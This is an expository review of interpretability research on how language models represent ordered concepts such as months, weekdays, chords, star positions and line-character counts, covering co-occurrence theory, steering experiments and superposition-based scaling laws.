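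| Values for spring, summer, autumn, winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | a + 2b + c |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | a − c |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | a − c |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | a − 2b + c |

As a check on the second line, the row for spring gives a·1 + b·0 + c·(−1) + b·0 = a − c, and the row for summer gives b − b = 0.

PCA first centres the points by subtracting their average position, which removes the pattern that is the same for every season. Of the remaining patterns, the pair with eigenvalue a − c comes first if a − c is greater than a − 2b + c, that is, when b is greater than c. Spring then lies at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), up to a common scale. The seasons lie in order around a circle because each occurs more often with its neighbours than with its opposite.

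With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the pair has an eigenvalue of 0.8 and the alternating pattern has 0.2. If b and c were swapped, the pair would have 0.5 and the alternating pattern 1.1. The main axis would then put spring and autumn at one end and summer and winter at the other. Symmetry alone guarantees waves, but whether the slowest wave is the largest depends on a further fact about text.

The alternating pattern is still present in the first case. It raises spring and autumn slightly and lowers summer and winter, so the four points lie on the rim of a saddle. With these numbers, the circle has a radius of 0.63 and the points rise and fall by 0.22. The twice-a-year wave bends the circle of months in the same way, and researchers have compared the result to a Pringle.

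This derivation doesn't require a shortage of dimensions. Word embeddings with as many dimensions as words would still put the months on a circle, whereas the circle in the bag-of-words network disappeared as the number of dimensions grew. The results differ because the bag-of-words network is trained to reproduce each word separately, while a word embedding is trained to reproduce the relations between words. With enough dimensions, the bag-of-words network performs best when it keeps every word apart. Language models are probably closer to word embeddings, because it can be useful for words that lead to similar predictions to have similar vectors, as Bricken and colleagues suspected when they found clusters. If so, the geometry of related words isn't only a side effect of superposition.

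### Ripples, timelines and maps

When co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, slower waves have larger eigenvalues. The first two coordinates therefore form a smooth loop or arc, and later ones add finer ripples. This may explain why curves in language models bend through more dimensions than seem necessary to represent a single quantity.

Besides the statistics of text, another possible reason for these shapes is that a family of concepts bends so that it stays easy to compare with several other families at once, as Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*. They found that the steps between descriptions of water, such as from "icy water" to "boiling water", have a pattern of similarities like that of the steps between temperatures in degrees. The rank correlation was 0.62 in one layer of a small Gemma model, compared with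 about 0.3 when they shuffled the labels. This shows that the two families are arranged alike, but not yet that the need for comparison causes the bending.

Years don't wrap around, so their curve is open and its waves needn't complete a whole number of cycles. If two such waves supply the horizontal and vertical positions of a point, the point traces a Lissajous curve, the looping figure familiar from oscilloscopes. Karkada and colleagues predicted these curves for the years 1700 to 2020 and found them in their Wikipedia embeddings. The measured curves have kinks at the two world wars, where Wikipedia's heavy coverage of those years weakly breaks the symmetry.

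The waves also explain why a linear probe can read a date or a position from a curved arrangement. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and adding more waves improves the approximation. If the probe uses the top r components and the concept has D dimensions, the theory gives a squared error that falls as r^(−1/D). Halving the squared error therefore takes twice as many components on a timeline, where D is 1, and four times as many on a map, where D is 2. The researchers tested this rate on the years 1900 to 2020, and the error fell as predicted on the years used to fit the probe. The error on other years was worse when there were nearly as many components as examples, because the probe overfit.

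For places, the researchers assumed that the co-occurrence of two American states' names in text depends only on the distance between the states. The states are too unevenly spaced for a neat formula, so the researchers computed the resulting patterns numerically. The largest patterns vary slowly across the country, and similar ones appeared in word embeddings, the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma and the language model Gemma 2 2B.

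The city map came from the task alone. Here, embeddings form a map because nearby places occur together in text, even though no task requires directions. A map inside a language model could therefore come from the task, the statistics of text, or both, and we can't tell which from its shape.

The match with language models is encouraging, but the test is not very stringent. Gemma 2 2B has two billion parameters and EmbeddingGemma about 0.3 billion, so both are far from the frontier. Much of the comparison also consists of plots that look alike. In Gemma 2 2B, the largest pattern among the states picked out names made of two tokens, such as New York. The researchers left this pattern out because it was unrelated to geography. Years that share their last digits also had similar representations, because the model processes a year digit by digit. In word embeddings, the theory predicts the relative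 sizes of the waves roughly correctly but usually gets their absolute size wrong. Its simplest version assumes that M\* has no negative eigenvalues, but the real table has about as many negative as positive ones.

### Removing the evidence for the circle

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months depends on the pattern in which months occur together. They set every entry for a pair of months in M\* to zero, as though months occurred together only as often as chance predicts, and calculated embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their embeddings came close to the original values of the zeroed entries.

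The information survived in other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and for "beach" it is the other way round. The researchers model this with a latent variable, a quantity that affects the text without being written in it, in this case the time of year t. Each seasonal word i has its own peak time tᵢ, and its frequency varies around its average:

P(i | t) = P(i)·(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

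The function g is highest at zero, falls on both sides and averages zero over the year. If words depend on the season but are otherwise independent, averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of two words depend only on the gap between their peaks. Translation symmetry then follows from the model and no longer has to be assumed.

This also explains the robustness. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the experiment changed only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, too few to affect the leading waves much. The circle also survives because the embeddings have only 1,000 dimensions, so they keep the broad patterns but not the edit. If they had as many dimensions as there are words, their dot products would have to match the altered table, including its zeros, and the circle would disappear.

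In a smaller version of the test, the researchers calculated embeddings from only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs set to zero. The months came out in order, but the order was lost when the researchers replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen". This is good evidence for the latent variable, because the theory correctly predicts which added words will fail to put the months in order.

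This result makes it harder to test these ideas by editing a language model's training text. Deleting every sentence that mentions two months would probably leave the circle in place, but that would not refute the claim that text statistics cause it. An edit would have to remove seasonal patterns in word use across the whole vocabulary. The experiment altered a table of statistics for word embeddings, which takes very little compute. Retraining a language model on edited text would be a stronger test.

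### Chords and stars

Shifting the calendar by a month is one kind of symmetry, and in October 2026 *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, by Storan, Tolias and Miolane, extended the theory to others. In mathematics, a group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as all the rotations of a sphere. If applying any member of the group to a family of words leaves their co-occurrence table unchanged, the group determines the basic patterns from which the embeddings must be built, and the text determines only how large each pattern is. For the months, these patterns are the waves from the earlier theory. In a corpus of 17 million words, the predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

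The musical case is new. There are 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords, and two operations turn one into another. Transposition moves a chord up or down, and inversion turns it upside down, which exchanges major and minor. Storan and colleagues counted which chords occur close together in 371 chorales by Bach. Their table has 300 separate entries. A table that both operations left unchanged would need only 19 numbers, and those 19 explain 82% of the variation in the real table. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came near 82%.

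The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords. In the chorales the largest such pattern is the circle of fifths, a traditional musical arrangement in which C is next to G and G is next to D. The predicted positions had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the embeddings and 0.91 with the activations of ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences. The second figure is weaker support than it looks, because the researchers estimated the sizes of the patterns from ChordBERT's own activations. That comparison therefore tests the symmetry but not whether chord counts cause it.

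The third case involves much larger language models, with around 100 billion parameters. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) found that these models hold a map of the night sky that a probe can decode. The best representations located objects with a median error of 12° to 21°. Storan and colleagues reasoned that if the angle between two stars determines how often they appear together in text, rotating the sky leaves these statistics unchanged. The patterns should then be spherical harmonics, which are the equivalent on a sphere of sine waves on a circle. The three simplest are the coordinates of a point on the sphere. The next five vary faster and correspond to the ripples in a curve.

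In the activations of Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the simplest harmonics came first, followed by the next group and then signs of a third. The average cosine similarity with the true positions of 188 objects was 0.92 for the first group, against 0.12 after shuffling, and 0.73 for the second, against 0.17. Five of the seven models examined had the harmonics in this order. The second group is the better evidence, because a model could store three coordinates without it.

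Whether the pattern came from co-occurrence is less clear. To check, the researchers looked at 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which objects close together in the sky tended to occur close together in the text. Those four books, about 131,000 words in total, gave a rough sphere with a cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling. This result is less surprising because the researchers chose the books for their fit, though that choice didn't guarantee it. A simulation suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind would be enough to match the model, and a model of this size could easily have been trained on that much.

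But the model's training text also includes many passages in which the same names refer to something else. In the 17-million-word corpus, co-occurrence had no detectable relation to position in the sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found the sphere most prominent when the prompt was about what is near an object in the night sky, so the model may depend on the prompt to bring out the astronomical sense of the names.

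Angles also explain only about half of the variation in Mistral's similarities between objects. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose months, chords and stars because these families have a clear symmetry, and that many families of words will have none.

### From circles to trees

Karkada and colleagues left hierarchical concepts, such as kinds of animal, for later work. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) fills part of this gap using WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Words closer together in WordNet's tree occur together more often, and the excess over chance falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them.

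The example of the seasons can be adapted to two categories by using the words bird, fish, flower and tree. Each word's entry is a with itself, b with the other word in its category and c with either word in the other category, so the row for bird is (a, b, c, c) instead of (a, b, c, b). After centring, the pattern that separates animals from plants has eigenvalue a + b − 2c, while those that separate bird from fish and flower from tree each have a − b. With the same numbers as before, these are 1.1 and 0.5. The animal-plant pattern has the larger eigenvalue whenever b is greater than c, which is also the condition that put the seasons on a circle.

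Nava and Wyart prove that this happens in binary trees of any depth, including the words for the broader categories, provided that co-occurrence is positive and always falls with distance. The symmetry is now that two sibling branches can swap places. They tested the prediction on many trees of 15 words taken from WordNet. It matched both word embeddings and the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score next tokens far better than it did when they shuffled the words.

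Nava and Wyart's model also reproduces a pattern that other researchers had explained by its usefulness. In Gemma, the step from a broad concept to a narrower one is nearly at right angles to the broad concept's own direction, which would let a model change "bird" to "fish" without disturbing "animal". Embeddings calculated from co-occurrence alone have the same property. They conclude that such organisation may be useful for function "but is not driven by it". Their work shows that usefulness isn't needed to explain the pattern, but it doesn't rule out that usefulness also plays a part, since a trained language model could keep or strengthen a useful arrangement that it first got from word statistics.

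### What context changes

All these proofs concern models that give each word one vector, whatever the sentence. A language model starts with one vector per word, then changes it at every layer in response to the surrounding text. For example, the month May belongs between April and June on the circle, but the word is more often a verb, and its word embedding lies off the circle. It also lies off the circle in Gemma 2 2B when the month is the whole prompt. After "The month of the year is", May moves to its place between April and June as the activations pass through the layers. Karkada and colleagues observed this but have no theory of it.

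Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, studied attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens. They averaged how much each kind of token attends to each other kind across a large body of text, then used the averages to calculate how a token's typical position changes from layer to layer. This worked well in models from GPT-2 to one with 14 billion parameters. It worked less well when they used co-occurrence instead of the attention averages, so the statistics of the text aren't a full substitute for knowledge of the trained model. But co-occurrence and average attention are strongly correlated, which Adler and colleagues think is why co-occurrence explains as much as it does.

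They also found that early in training, three Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, predicted ordinary text no worse when their attention was replaced by its average. Later in training, as the models learned to use context, the replacement worsened predictions more and more. A theory based on average statistics should therefore fit a model better early in training than late.

A prompt can even replace the circle. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, told models that the only valid order of the days was a scrambled one, starting for example with Wednesday, then Monday. They measured how well the distances between the days matched each order, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, just before it answered, the score was 0.87 for the new order and −0.03 for the calendar. Without such an instruction, models score about 0.6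 to 0.8 for the natural order of weekdays, months or clock hours. A Qwen model with nine billion parameters kept the calendar order despite the instruction. When the prompt arranged the days in a tree instead, layers that matched depth in the tree replaced the circle.

The large model still had the old circle. At the token for the day itself, the activations followed the calendar, and the new order replaced it only towards the end of the sentence. This is consistent with word statistics supplying a default arrangement and later processing building whatever the prompt requires. Co-occurrence could predict the default arrangement, but it can't predict an order invented for the experiment.

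Some quantities have no default of this kind. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, represents the number of characters so far in a line of text along a curve. This count isn't a word and has no row in M\*, so the model has to calculate it from the lengths of the tokens. The curve has ripples much like those of the years, but its origin is probably closer to that of the 113-hour clock, whose shape came from what the network had to calculate.

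## What do studies of large models reveal, and where can they mislead?

A language model could learn an ordered circle of months from word statistics and never use it. To find out whether the model uses the circle, researchers have to move a point on it and see how the model's answers change. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) was the first paper to do this for concepts in a language model.

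### The circles of weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. A plane in activation space fails their test if some rotation splits it into two independent quantities, as latitude and longitude roughly are, or into features that never occur together, such as two breeds of dog. A circle passes because knowing a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions.

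Their search grouped dictionary entries with similar directions. This relied on the autoencoder's training penalty, which discourages using several entries at once. Because of the penalty, the dictionary tends to learn many entries spread around a circle, each similar to its neighbours, rather than a few that must be combined for almost every point. The whole circle therefore ends up in one group. The researchers then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted them. The days and months appeared in order around circles in both GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 Small. The circle was usually in the second and third principal components, while the first measured how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

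The experiments used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about as many as by guessing, even though its activations also contain circles for weekdays and months. So a circle in the activations doesn't prove that a model can calculate with it.

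In each of the two larger models, Engels and colleagues found a plane in which the days of the week lay on a circle. They moved the point for the prompt's day to another day's position and set the rest of the day token's activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggested that the model uses the point's angle to determine the day.

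The researchers derived that plane from prompts whose days they knew. They also tested the plane from the dictionary groups, which had been found without labels. It worked slightly less well at layer 8 of Mistral, but when they applied both layer-8 planes at layer 6, only the dictionary plane still changed the answers.

This is good evidence that the model uses the circle to represent the day in its calculation, but much weaker evidence that it gets its answer by rotating the circle. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) builds on research suggesting that Llama-3.1-8B adds months in base 10.

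### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line

Much of the text that models train on, such as source code, emails and court rulings, has lines of limited width. A reader can see where a line is about to end, but a model receives tokens that aren't labelled with their lengths. In a study that first appeared in October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues worked out most of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line. In their main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the last one so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. "Aluminum" won't fit, so Haiku predicts a new line. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits, and Haiku predicts it.

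To do this, the model has to track how many characters the line already contains. It represents this count along the six-dimensional curve described earlier. Each of the ten dictionary entries along the curve covers a range of counts. These ranges widen as the count rises, and usually two entries are active at once. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from these ten entries alone, the rebuilt curve closely followed the original, with slight kinks near the entries.

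Gurnee and colleagues treat the entries and the curve as dual descriptions of one object. A count can be described as a pattern of strengths across a few entries or as a position along a curve, and apart from reconstruction error, both descriptions contain the same information. The curve is simpler. The researchers say that using only the entries adds a "complexity tax", because the entries break one smooth operation into many small interactions.

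To test the curve, they deleted its six dimensions from an early layer, which made predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. They also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, changing only those six dimensions, and this was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

Haiku then compares the count with the width of earlier lines, which it stores at the line-break tokens along a similar curve. The comparison happens in attention heads. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier one, and it gives the most weight to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. Some heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the query for a given count lines up with the key for a slightly larger width.

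A simplified case shows why this works. The counts and widths both lie on a circle at 2° per character, with the counts rotated by a further 10°. The dot product is then largest when the width exceeds the count by five, whether the lines are 60 or 120 characters wide. If the count and the width were each a single number, the dot product would be their ordinary product, which keeps growing as the line fills and has no peak near the end.

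A single attention head isn't enough to track how many characters remain, because its output is similar with 5 left and with 17. Haiku uses several heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a curve that represents the number of characters remaining. Two dimensions capture 92% of the curve's variance. After finding the first of these heads, the researchers correctly predicted others, which is a better test of the geometric account than a plot that looks right.

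Finally, the model has to compare the characters remaining with the length of the next word. Late in the network, it represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular parts of the space. Adding the two vectors therefore preserves both numbers, and a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. The researchers calculated such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. It ranked a position that needed a line break above one that didn't 91% of the time.

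The account also led to a way to fool the model. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous line break, attend to the characters "@@" in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium example drew those heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction of a new line. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were nearly all associated with code.

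### A toy model of the ripples

The curve has ripples that don't seem necessary for representing a simple count. Activations for nearby counts are similar, those for counts further apart point in somewhat opposite directions, and those for counts even further apart are slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues explained this pattern with their own toy models.

In one simulation, 100 points move on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels all the others, and the two ends of the series are joined to avoid edge effects. The points settle into a rippled curve like Haiku's. (As printed, the force formula in the appendix switches from attraction to repulsion after the third neighbour, which may be a misprint.) In three dimensions, the curve resembles the seam of a baseball, a shape that other researchers had found in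 representations of colours, dates and years.

The simulation contains no text and no neural network, so it shows that ripples can arise just from packing many points into few dimensions while keeping neighbours close. The simulation is less impressive as a prediction because the researchers chose the number of dimensions and the range of attraction to match what they had measured in Haiku.

The toy also lacks the property that matters most for Haiku. An attention head has to slide the curve along itself with a linear operation, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that a typical curve from the simulation doesn't allow this. They therefore give a second construction, which starts with points around a circle in a high-dimensional space, each similar only to its neighbours. It keeps only the few largest waves in the table of similarities, much like the waves that put the months on a circle.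 Dropping the smaller waves leaves ripples, and a linear operation can now move every point to the next one's position. Waves of this kind capture at most 10% less of the variance in Haiku's curve than PCA does. Both toys explain how the curve looks, but only the second also explains how the model can use it. Someone who judged them only by their resemblance to Haiku's curve could easily have missed this difference.

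### Natural tasks and researcher time

Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that come naturally to a language model, even if other tasks interest people more. Line breaks are common in training data, and even a model with 70 million parameters can learn to predict them. The researchers suspect Haiku's mechanism for predicting line breaks was so clear because the model does the task so well. Weekday sums are a less natural task by this standard, since even Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B got about four in ten wrong.

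Choosing tasks that are likely to have a clear mechanism is a sensible way to find mechanisms, but it makes the results less representative. Finding a clear mechanism in such a task is only weak evidence of how orderly the rest of the model is.

The method is also slow. The team first tried to understand line-breaking with probes and interventions alone and made little progress, partly because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately. They learned what to look for from dictionary entries, but still had to test those entries on text written for the purpose and then work out the geometry by hand. They admit that the geometric approach is "expensive in researcher time" and may be limited in scope. It is much harder to know which curve to look for when the concept is something like sarcasm than when it is a character count, which a program can calculate for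 any text.

### Looking for the curve in open models

Outsiders can't inspect Haiku's weights, so they can only look for the same mechanism in models with open weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tests five model families on web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The GPT-2 models predicted only 12–20% of the line breaks correctly. Pythia-410m, which is smaller than the largest GPT-2, predicted 64%, and the Gemma 2 models predicted 71–78%. T-Tech concludes that training data probably matters more than size.

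The curve appeared in the models that did well, with some differences. Three dimensions held at least 94% of the variance among the average activations in these models, whereas Haiku's curve needed six to reach 95%. The count was also easiest to read somewhat later in the network, typically around the fifth or sixth layer. In the strongest cases the curve made one full turn in about 155 characters, which T-Tech notes is close to the width of the lines. This match may reflect the test more than the models, because the largest waves in a smooth series tend to be about as long as the series itself. Repeating the analysis with lines of 80 characters would help settle this.

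T-Tech's evidence is correlational, but Todd and colleagues intervened on the curve in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing its three main dimensions made the model's line breaks much worse, while removing three random dimensions did little. The researchers then trained a small addition to the weights only to make the curve closer to a perfect helix, with no reward for correct line breaks. The model's average error in line-break position fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3.

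When Todd and colleagues copied the tidied helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the improvement after training must have come from other changes that the training made. The model needs those dimensions, but a neater helix alone hardly helps it. Without the copying experiment, the training result would have looked like strong confirmation that the shape of the curve controls the behaviour.

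The closest match to the Haiku result comes from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) prompted it to write sentences with a set number of words and found three attention heads whose combined output grew as the end approached. The same heads work when the length is only implied. If a prompt contains two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will end at the same point. When the researchers replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with those from shorter strings, the model usually predicted that the third would end at about the shorter length. Inside these heads, the target length and the current position lie on two curves that line up when the position reaches the target. Haiku has the same arrangement, and the two models come from different companies,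 though two of the three researchers had also worked on the Haiku study.

Other quantities have less regular geometry. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied bracket depth, indentation, table position and number size in three models with 2.6 to 9.2 billion parameters. They report nearly one-dimensional curves for bracket depth and table columns, two or three dimensions for indentation, and no coherent curve for number size. The bracket result is weaker than it sounds because, in Gemma 2 2B, text outside any brackets has its own direction while depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. That single outlier could account for most of the variance along one line.

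Bassi and Tomar also warn that a curve through averages may not describe individual tokens. In nearly all these studies, researchers average the activations for each value and then connect the averages. For weekdays, that gives only seven points, with large gaps between them.

### Does anything lie between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues noticed that plain mentions of the days of the week form seven clusters with nothing in between. They then gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and the activations moved towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

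Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues seemed to strengthen the case in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages in Llama 3.1 8B and moved the activation along it at layer 28, near the output. The model's probabilities shifted smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When they moved the activation in a straight line across the circle instead, the probabilities jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

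Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, built the curve in the same way but moved the activation at layer 2, so that the rest of the network could respond. Equal steps around the circle now had little effect near each day and a large effect between days. They also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 affects layer 28, both on the circle and around it. They found seven regions of low sensitivity, one for each day, stretching inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel. Real activations tend to sit where small disturbances have little effect, so this suggests that the model treats the days as seven separate states.

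The researchers then looked for inputs that might fill the gaps between days. Adding a clock time to a day moved its activation around the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Llama represents the time of day, but almost entirely outside the plane of the circle. In prompts about when a train leaves, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the plane that separates early from late changed the predicted time by one to two hours.

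When a prompt was uncertain about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed on one day's spoke and moved towards the centre as the uncertainty grew, so these prompts didn't fill the gaps between spokes either.

The evidence from ordinary text needs more interpretation. Gupta and colleagues took about 33,000 web excerpts ending in a weekday, and at first the gaps between days did not look empty. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days are only 0.90 of the radius apart. The researchers then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 and left seven clear clusters. The preceding text apparently shifts all seven days together, so a point can land in a gap without representing anything between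 two days.

A curve fitted through averages shows the order of the values and roughly how far apart they are, but its path between the averages depends on the researcher's choice of curve. Wurgaft and colleagues did observe smooth behaviour, but activations at layer 28 translate fairly directly into probabilities, so blending two activations might be expected to blend two predictions. None of this undermines the circle itself or the experiments in which Engels and colleagues moved the activation from one day to another. It is also consistent with the circle arising from word statistics, which can put seven words in order without creating anything between them.

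Gupta and colleagues' results also have limits. In Llama, sensitivity to movement around the circle is 3.7 times higher between days than at the days themselves, but sensitivity across all directions is only 12% higher. In GPT-2 XL, the figures are 1.3 times and 1%. The model's scores for the weekday names account for part, but not all, of the pattern. Researchers don't fully understand why regions of low sensitivity form, or whether these regions reliably mark the activations that real inputs produce.

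Weekdays are also a poor place to look for continuity, because there are only seven and each has its own word. Colours and temperatures really are continuous, and Bhalla and colleagues found that moving between averages for them changed a model's outputs smoothly, so the early-layer test would be worth repeating on them. Character counts seem even better candidates. The probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to identify the exact count were typically off by about five characters, so activations for neighbouring counts probably overlap and leave no gaps like those between the days.

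### What researchers can't check

Without a list of the true features, researchers can't easily tell whether a search has missed most of them. Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 dictionary entries on a test of whether each group needs two dimensions. The weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Another reasonable way of combining the scores put the months 105th. Engels and colleagues don't know whether the other high-scoring groups are meaningless or represent something nobody has recognised, so Mendel's worry about the streetlight effect still applies.

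Automatic labels can miss what a dictionary entry does. T-Tech compared machine-written descriptions of entries with how those entries respond to position in a line, and found that the descriptions often sounded plausible but missed the entries' role in counting. Gurnee and colleagues had similar trouble when they read example texts themselves. Dozens of entries looked vaguely related to line breaks until they tested the entries on text with known counts.

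Restricted access to a model makes disagreements between studies harder to resolve. The Haiku study relied on a dictionary of ten million entries for a model whose weights Anthropic hasn't released. If an open model needs three dimensions where Haiku needed six, outsiders can't tell whether the difference comes from the models or the methods.

The models are also old or small by the standards of late 2026:

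| Model | Released | Parameters | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 0.1–1.5 billion | Circles of days, months and years |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | Interventions on days and months |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | 2024 | 8 and 70 billion | Interventions on days, months and counts |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024 | Undisclosed | Line-breaking |

Haiku was the small, cheap model in its family when Anthropic released it, and frontier models have had two more years of development since. Newer papers often use models of similar size. In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) studied the number of independent directions in which activations vary around a given text. This number rose from the early to the middle layers in all three models, Pythia-6.9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Apertus-8B. Agreement between different developers' models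 is useful evidence, but all three have between 6.9 and 8 billion parameters, so we can infer little from it about much larger models.

Some of these findings probably carry over to current frontier models. Those models presumably still train on text with fixed-width lines, and a mechanism that appears in both Haiku and a 70-billion-parameter Llama is unlikely to have disappeared. But T-Tech's comparison of GPT-2 with Pythia suggests that a model's training data can matter more than its size, and outsiders know little about what the newest models train on. Researchers at the companies that build frontier models are best placed to run these experiments on them.

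## Do predictions from toy models hold in large models?

A toy model's prediction can hold in a large model in three ways. The weakest is a match in shape, as when features lie in a circle in both models. A stronger one is a numerical match, where a quantity calculated from the toy model agrees with a measurement in large models. The strongest is a match in mechanism, where both networks get from input to output by the same steps.

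A matching shape is weak evidence that a toy model and a large model share a mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same shape, as with the circles of months and of modular addition. A number is less likely to match by chance, especially if rival theories predict other values, but two mechanisms can still give the same number. To show that a mechanism transfers, researchers have to change a step inside the large model and check that the output changes as the toy model predicts. The bag-of-words network has so far matched large language models only in shape. Prieto and colleagues compared its circles and clusters with published ones but ran no experiments inside a large model.

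### A prediction about width

A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls roughly as a power of the model's size. Researchers call this relationship a scaling law. The usual explanation is that the things a model has to learn vary in frequency according to a power law, and larger models learn more of the rare ones. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a modified version of the 2022 toy model to develop a different explanation, based on superposition.

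The researchers kept the architecture but made some features much more common than others, for example by making the probability of feature i proportional to 1/i^a. They used weight decay to control superposition without changing the data. With enough ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the weights, the network represented only the most common features. They call this weak superposition. With negative weight decay, which pushes the length of each feature's vector towards 1, the network represented all the features. They call this strong superposition.

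In weak superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network leaves out, so it follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^a, with a > 1, and the network keeps the m most common features, then the total probability of the rest falls roughly as 1/m^(a−1). With a = 1.2, doubling the width m removes only 13% of the loss.

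In strong superposition, the loss comes from interference, and the squared error depends on the squared overlap (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² between two features' directions. The ReLU and the bias remove some of this error, but Liu and colleagues argue that neither changes how the error depends on width.

If a direction of length 1 in m dimensions favours no axis, its squared overlap with another feature's direction is 1/m on average, which is 0.02 in 50 dimensions and 0.01 in 100. This is because the squares of its m coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/m on average. We can choose the first axis to lie along the other feature's direction, which makes the first coordinate the dot product of the two directions.

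Carefully chosen directions interfere only slightly less than random ones. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. With 1,000 features in 50 dimensions, the minimum is 0.019, compared with 0.020 for random directions. Doubling the width therefore roughly halves the interference, whether the directions are random or chosen to minimize it.

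Liu and colleagues trained networks with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. In strong superposition, the loss fell as a power of the number of dimensions. The exponent was 1.01 when feature frequencies decreased exponentially, 1.0 when they followed a power law and 0.89 when they decreased linearly. It also stayed near 1 when more features were present at once.

The rule fails if feature frequencies fall too steeply. Only about m²/2 directions can have overlaps as small as the argument requires, so the network crowds the rarest features together. When a is above about 1.5, those rare features dominate the loss and the exponent rises to 2(a − 1). The researchers found this pattern by experiment and can explain its two extremes, but they haven't solved the model mathematically.

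### Testing the exponent on language models

A language model's last matrix, the language-model head, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's row with the final activation. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. Token frequencies followed a power law with a close to 1, within the range where the toy model predicts an exponent of 1.

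They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

L = C/m^α + L₀

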